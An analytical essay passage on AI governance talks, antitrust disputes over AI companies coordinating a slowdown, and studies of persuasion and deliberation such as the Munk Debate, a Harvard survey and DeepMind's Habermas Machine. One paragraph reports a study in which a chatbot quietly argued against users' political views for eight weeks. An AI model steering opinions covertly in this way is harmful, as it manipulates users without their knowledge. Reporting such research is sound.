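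In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), the NYU Center on International Cooperation proposed six outcomes for the dialogue, including a global framework for testing frontier models. The center expected these outcomes to take at least the first two sessions, and the second is due in New York in 2027, so it is too early to call the dialogue a failure for not having produced them.

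### Whether closed doors make people candid

Supporters of closed talks say the talks work because people speak candidly. This is right only if people hold back less in private than in public, and what they say in private then affects what somebody does.

The anonymous accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI employees support the first premise. Whether the second holds depends on who attends. Many closed meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule keeps a researcher's name out of the newspapers, but it doesn't protect her from a manager who is also at the meeting. A Chinese scientist may have to report to officials when he gets home, and a company's delegates may arrive with instructions from its lawyers. Before the September summit, the state news agency Xinhua called the exchanges on AI "candid, in-depth and constructive"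 in a report carried by China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Outsiders can learn very little from the word "candid", because diplomats often use it for meetings at which they disagreed.

Nobody appears to have tested the third premise for AI by comparing participants' views before and after a dialogue. Arms control provides better evidence. American and Soviet scientists began meeting at the Pugwash conferences in 1957. In the 1960s the Americans argued there, and in a smaller study group, that missile defences would speed up the arms race because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's. Many Soviets found this perverse. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty,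 which strictly limited such defences.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists who had attended these meetings helped persuade their leaders. The Soviet position did change, whereas no one can point to a similar change resulting from the AI dialogues. But the Soviet Union also had reason to fear an expensive contest in missile defence with a richer rival, and might have signed for that reason alone. Evangelista also finds that influence in a centralised state depends on access to its leaders. A scientist with the leaders' attention could help change policy quickly, but could lose that influence when the leaders changed. This may be relevant to dialogues with Chinese scientists, some of whom advise their government.

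Unofficial talks in other regions have a weaker record. *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye's study of such talks in the Middle East and South Asia, found that they could change how participants saw each other and the problem, but that the new ideas often failed to reach a wider public or official policy.

The closest case in AI so far is the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University had been discussing military AI in unofficial talks since 2019. But the United States had already adopted this rule in 2022, so at least on the American side the agreement announced an existing view. The agreement was still worth making, because each government could now be sure the other had said the same thing.

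### Whether private agreement helps anyone outside

Critics of closed talks reply that outsiders can't know what the participants agreed or check whether they keep to it. The first complaint is fair for the talks between AI companies, but not for the scientists' dialogues, where participants talk in private and then publish a signed text. This keeps much of the candour and lets outsiders see what the group accepts, but they can't see who objected or what the group left out to get everyone's signature.

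Secrecy can also leave the participants themselves without common knowledge of what was said. In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four inspections a year would be enough to police a ban on nuclear tests. Dean said he had mentioned only eight to ten. With no agreed record of the conversation, neither government could prove its version. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal.

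The second complaint also applies to published agreements, since a signed text shows what people promised but not what they did. Embedded evaluators could provide the missing information at Anthropic, which had begun working with some by November, according to Amodei.

If Dana and Eli were the only people who had to act, a private understanding between them would be enough. In practice, their boards must approve the cost, their staff must carry out the slowdown, and other companies must decide whether to join, so these people need to know about the agreement too.

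### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Outsiders may also suspect that a private understanding between competitors is a conspiracy against customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (November 2025) that fear of this law could deter companies from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even where this would clearly benefit the public. An article on the legal site Lawfare added that the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter a cautious company.

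In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors and the exemption would make this worse (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, but the administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which also describes the exemption companies sought as broad rather than narrow.

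Three days after Ferguson spoke, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. They claim the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of what customers pay for. According to Stan, the complaint alleges that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public. It contains no leaked emails and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. It treats Amodei's remark that the companies would need a waiver as evidence that they knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent.

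The September statements helped make it common knowledge that the companies were willing to slow down, and the lawsuit now uses them as evidence of an illegal agreement. Under antitrust law, rivals may each decide to do the same thing, even after watching each other, but they may not commit to a common plan. The court must decide whether four public posts amount to a commitment. Meanwhile, executives have a reason to say less in public about pacing, which would make it harder for them to learn each other's intentions.

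The charge of collusion assumes that the companies would gain from a slowdown, that talks would let them arrange one, and that nobody could separate the safety talks from the arrangement. The first is plausible. Training new models is expensive, and a company that is ahead would like to stay there. The second is plainly true, since that is what pacing means. The third is the weakest, because companies can cooperate in ways that restrain competition to very different degrees. This is a rough guide, not a statement of how a court would rule:

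| What Dana's and Eli's companies do together | What it could achieve | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tell each other about flaws and incidents | Both know that the danger is real and that the other knows it | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Test each other's models | Each can check some of the other's claims | Low to moderate |
| Write a common safety standard | Each knows what the other has promised | Moderate, since a costly standard can shut out small rivals |
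| Agree on a limit to the speed of progress | Neither has to slow down alone | High |

Sharing information could be enough if the two companies face a coordination problem and each has some reason to expect the other to slow down in response. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would need an enforceable agreement to limit their speed, which is the kind the law is most likely to forbid. Lawful talks are therefore likely to help most where the companies' interests already nearly align.

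Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they still want companies to talk about safety and propose ways to structure the talks until Washington provides better leadership. This is a sensible distinction. If a government lawyer attends each meeting, the agenda excludes prices and release dates, and someone publishes the minutes, companies could still warn each other about a dangerous flaw but would find it much harder to collude. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

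Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome government guidance. One recalled that industries have often used safety to justify standards that suppressed competition. Another cited a 1978 case in which engineers argued for a ban on competitive bidding, saying low bids would produce unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to allow it. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't say how many experts replied, so the report is closer to a collection of opinions than a poll.

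Several of the experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan that companies have described to it. The department publishes these letters, so every company would know what the others had permission to discuss. But the letters don't bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. Only Congress could protect companies from private lawsuits, which is the best argument for changing the law. Congress wouldn't have to grant complete immunity. Lawfare suggests safe harbours for safety work, or a law modelled on the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks.

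Antitrust law targets collusion but does little to prevent regulatory capture. Even if companies never fixed prices or the pace of development, officials who relied on them for information could come to see the problem as the companies do. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic has conceded that one company pausing alone wouldn't create "the wider deliberative process that is currently missing". Talks held only among companies wouldn't create that process either.

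### Informing legislators directly

In a February 2026 post about ControlAI's briefings to politicians, Gabriel Alfour argued that campaigners should spend less effort on getting experts to agree and more on telling legislators about the danger. The argument holds only if legislators don't know the case for concern, hearing it changes what they are willing to support, and their support leads to policy.

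ControlAI's experience in Britain supports the first two. Most of the lawmakers its staff briefed knew little about AI beforehand, yet more than 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement by July. Few expert dialogues produce a result so easy to count. But ControlAI didn't ask lawmakers for their views before briefing them, and those who accepted an invitation may have been more sympathetic than those who declined. A signature is better evidence than attendance that someone has changed position, but a politician can sign a statement after one conversation and give it little further thought.

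The third premise has less support. Even if all the signatories sat in the UK Parliament, they would make up only about a tenth of its members, and signing a statement does not commit anyone to vote for a particular bill. In a parliamentary system, ministers usually decide which bills can pass.

Nobody has compared the effects of briefings and expert dialogues, which serve different purposes. In a briefing, a British legislator can learn why some scientists fear extinction. She will probably then ask whether other scientists agree, and whether China would accept the same limits. Her briefer can answer the first question more convincingly by showing her a text signed by both Chinese and Western scientists. The second depends on the Chinese government, and British legislators can't find out its answer from campaigners.

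## Experiments on moderated discussion and public debate

For public debates, citizens' forums and discussion software, unlike the private talks on AI, researchers have compared what participants believed before and after. Most participants were ordinary members of the public. These studies measure different things, and it is easy to confuse four possible results. Suppose Ann puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30 percent, Ben puts it at 2 percent, and they spend a weekend discussing it:

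| Possible result | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| People change their view | Both go up by 5 points, to 35 and 7 percent | Ask for opinions before and after |
| The spread of views narrows | Ann falls to 25 and Ben rises to 7, so their average stays at 16 | Compare the gap before and after |
| People understand opponents better | Neither moves, but each can now state the other's argument | Have each summarise the other's case and let the other grade it |
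| People learn what others think | Neither moves, but Ben had guessed that Ann was at 80 percent and now knows better | Have people guess each other's opinions, then check |

A discussion can help people understand each other's arguments without bringing their opinions closer. After eight weeks, the sceptics and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration could list each other's main arguments but disagreed almost as much as before. For common knowledge, the most important result of a discussion is that participants learn each other's opinions. This isn't enough by itself, because if Ben learns Ann's opinion, Ann may not know that he has.

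### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debate of June 2023 considered the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended it against LeCun and Mitchell. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience accepted the motion, 33 percent rejected it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. Afterwards, 64 percent accepted it and 36 percent rejected it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this 3-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

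The swing in the audience vote is too small to show that either side won. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, explains that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and it is unknown how many people replied. If 500 randomly chosen audience members replied, chance alone could easily have moved the result by 4 points in either direction.

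The organisers also misread their own figure when they wrote that "only 3 percent" of the Munk Debates audience changed their opinions. The 3 points are the net change, meaning the share who turned against the motion minus the share who turned in favour. If 13 in every 100 turned against it and 10 turned in favour, the net change would still be 3 points, but 23 would have changed their minds. Even if the same people voted both times, anywhere from 3 to 69 in every 100 could have switched. The organisers could have found the actual number by linking each person's two votes.

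Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, thought LeCun and Mitchell's arguments were far weaker. A viewer who replied to him thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but moved towards Bengio because they had said only things the viewer already knew and agreed with. This is a sensible response, since an argument someone has already taken into account gives them no reason to change their view. The swing in a vote is therefore a poor measure of which side argued better.

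### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) linked each person's survey answers from before and after a discussion at Harvard. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both anonymous surveys.

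The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The size of the change depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
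|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers and experts had arrived with similar estimates, so the event raised the average but opened a gap between them. The fall in the experts' estimates means little because it comes from two people. The lack of any rise among experts is more interesting, and it fits Field's reading experiment, which barely changed experts' opinions. But only 87 of the 111 experts in that survey continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage.

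The Harvard result is weak evidence about how people would react to a balanced discussion. The audience chose to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, there was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. People also became more confident in their estimates, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had really updated their beliefs. But people can also grow more confident after an hour with a persuasive speaker and no committed opponent.

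### Messages and conversations

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk came last. According to the paper's summary, it was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

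This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them would change anyone's opinion. Existential risk could come last even if its messages alarmed many people, as long as the messages about jobs alarmed them more. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can distort the result. A single line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health theme.

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction is a hard subject because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The test didn't distinguish between these explanations. The last one fits what happened in the focus groups of August 2026, where participants took catastrophic risk seriously once they heard about the break-in at Hugging Face.

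The test also offers a little evidence about appeals to consensus. Within the themes of jobs and children, messages that described a concrete risk did better than messages saying that others agreed. Appeals to expert consensus about AI catastrophe have a further problem, because the experts disagree. A message could truthfully say that more than half of them worry that regulation will be too weak, but not that they agree on the chance of extinction.

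A conversation with an AI model persuades people more than a written message from the same model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions 41 to 52 percent more than a written message did. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

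*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that people need to be discussing an issue directly for a chatbot to change their opinions much. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as they liked. For some, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take someone to about the 64th percentile.

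None of these conversations was about AI risk, and the researchers chose basic income as a topic partly because few people care strongly about it. The models also argued for assigned positions. The results therefore show that people's views can be changed, but not that those views become more accurate or closer to one another.

### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll is designed to measure what the public would think after hearing both sides. The organisers survey a broadly representative sample and give participants briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal. Small groups discuss the proposals and agree on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views. The participants then take the survey again, and so does a control group that had no discussion.

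Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a community forum for Meta in October 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part over a weekend, with 1,108 others as controls. Software moderated the video discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet people to talk and stepping in when someone was rude.

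Most opinions hardly changed. Chang and colleagues compare participants with a control group on 36 proposals in each country. The changes in the two groups' ratings differed significantly on 7 proposals in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. This is 30 of the 144 comparisons, where about 7 would be expected by chance. The largest change was in Brazil, where participants turned against letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them. Their average rating, initially 5.1, fell by 1.1 points relative to the control group's.

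Some of the significant changes may not be due to discussion. In Germany, five of the eight significant changes were on proposals where participants already differed from the controls before the weekend, and all five narrowed that difference. This could happen if some of the original difference was due to chance and shrank when people answered again. Many people also tried a chatbot for the first time. The share of Americans in the forum who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5 to 71.3 percent, and they may have learned more from using one than from talking about it. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how AI models influence opinions, guards against this problem by having its control group chat with a model about travel.

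The views of people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally moved closer together. But the forum dealt with privacy, offensive jokes and artificial romance rather than catastrophe, and later polls have also kept to practical questions. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses if the agent had to get approval before acting.

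Young people's views on AI moved less than their views on some older issues. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data* (2024) covers 430 first-time voters. Their support for a federal role in preventing the sale or use of biased algorithms rose from 48.6 to 54.5 percent, while support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 62 to 48 percent. *Can deliberation have lasting effects?* found that participants in an earlier event in the same series still differed from a control group in how they voted about a year later. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement, so the result doesn't show that participants kept their new opinions on particular policies.

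### The Habermas Machine

Deliberative polls measure how opinions move but don't try to produce a text that everyone accepts. Google DeepMind built a system for that purpose and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups, usually of five people, who never spoke to each other. It works like this:

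1. Each person privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the best drafts.
5. The group ranks these drafts. Each person then privately criticises the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

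Suppose the question is whether governments should license the largest AI models, and the system has three drafts. Draft A would license all of them, draft B none, and draft C only those that show dangerous abilities in tests. The second model predicts these rankings:

| Group members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | A | C | B |
| Two people | B | C | A |
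| One person | C | A | B |

Three of the five people prefer C to A, and three of the five prefer C to B, so C wins, even though it would come last if people could vote only for their favourite. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed.

The 2024 study involved 5,734 people in Britain. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement the others preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals.

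Opinions also converged. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a five-person group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five groups, or about one person in 25. Agreement didn't change when people only read each other's opinions, without a group statement. This suggests that the mediation caused the convergence, though the effect was modest.

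In a separate test with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, opinions changed much more on some topics than on others. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. AI wasn't among the nine topics.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a group statement because the process was fair, even if it doesn't entirely match their own view. Such a statement is closer to what Stalnaker calls common ground than to shared belief. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a deeper objection from Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may work against real deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if all five people share a mistake about what AI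 can do, the statement will probably repeat it.

### Polis and Community Notes

Other tools look for agreement on claims that people have already written. Polis lets participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. It groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that every group accepts. Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar idea to notes that users write to correct posts or add context to them. It estimates how much of a note's support comes from raters who usually lean the same way, and publishes the note only if the remaining support is high enough.

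Dale, Narayanan and Megill, in *Understanding Americans' Views on AI*, used Polis with just over 1,000 Americans, who cast 87,317 votes on about 1,150 statements. The software found a group of 773 people who wanted many kinds of AI regulation, and a group of 273 who were more optimistic about AI and somewhat more worried about government overreach. Polis is meant to find statements that have support in both groups, even if other statements have more support overall. For example, a statement that 65 percent of each group accepts would fit that purpose better than one accepted by 90 percent of the larger group and 20 percent of the smaller one, although the second would have 72 percent support overall.

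Both groups accepted that social media should label posts made by AI, and that AI "must be regulated to prevent misuse". Accepting the second statement shows only limited agreement, because people can accept it while disagreeing about what counts as misuse. The evidence for each statement is also thin, since statements received about 76 votes on average, and only about 20 of those came from the smaller group if votes were spread evenly.

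Tools like these can help achieve the fourth result in the opening table. They can show people that their opponents accept something unexpected, without trying to persuade anyone. Researchers could test whether people believe this and remember it by asking them to guess the other group's answers a week later.

### What carries over to people with something at stake

Most participants in these studies knew little about the subject, and those who knew more tended to change their views less. An expert's view may stay the same because she has already considered the argument, in which case new evidence might still persuade her. Or she may be protecting a position she has defended for years, in which case new evidence might not help. The Harvard survey can't distinguish between these explanations. An experiment could do so by asking experts how each possible result of a test should change their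 estimates, then showing them the actual result, which none of them had seen.

Most of these participants also lose nothing by changing their minds. A woman who decides that chatbots shouldn't remember her conversations can go back to work on Monday as usual. If Dana decides that her company's next model is too dangerous to build, she may have to oppose her chief executive or give up her shares. A minister who changes her mind has to explain it to her party. Either of them might resist the conclusion, or accept it and say nothing. None of these experiments recruited policymakers as a group, so they give no direct evidence of how policymakers would react.

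People with a stake in the outcome would also have reasons to game the process. If Dana's company expected a group statement to shape a new law, it could submit a more extreme opinion than its real one to pull the statement in its direction. Using rankings instead of scores helps, because participants can't gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but they can still lie about the order. The British volunteers who discussed the voting age had little reason to misrepresent their views.

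Tools that reveal opinions may carry over to AI risk better than attempts to change them, since they can work even if nobody changes their mind. Employees of an AI company could vote anonymously on each other's statements about the next release, then all see which statements both the worried and the unworried accept. But in a small team a manager could guess who wrote what, and employees who fear the company may not trust software it runs. An outside organisation would probably have to collect the votes, as the organisers of the employees' open letters collected signatures.
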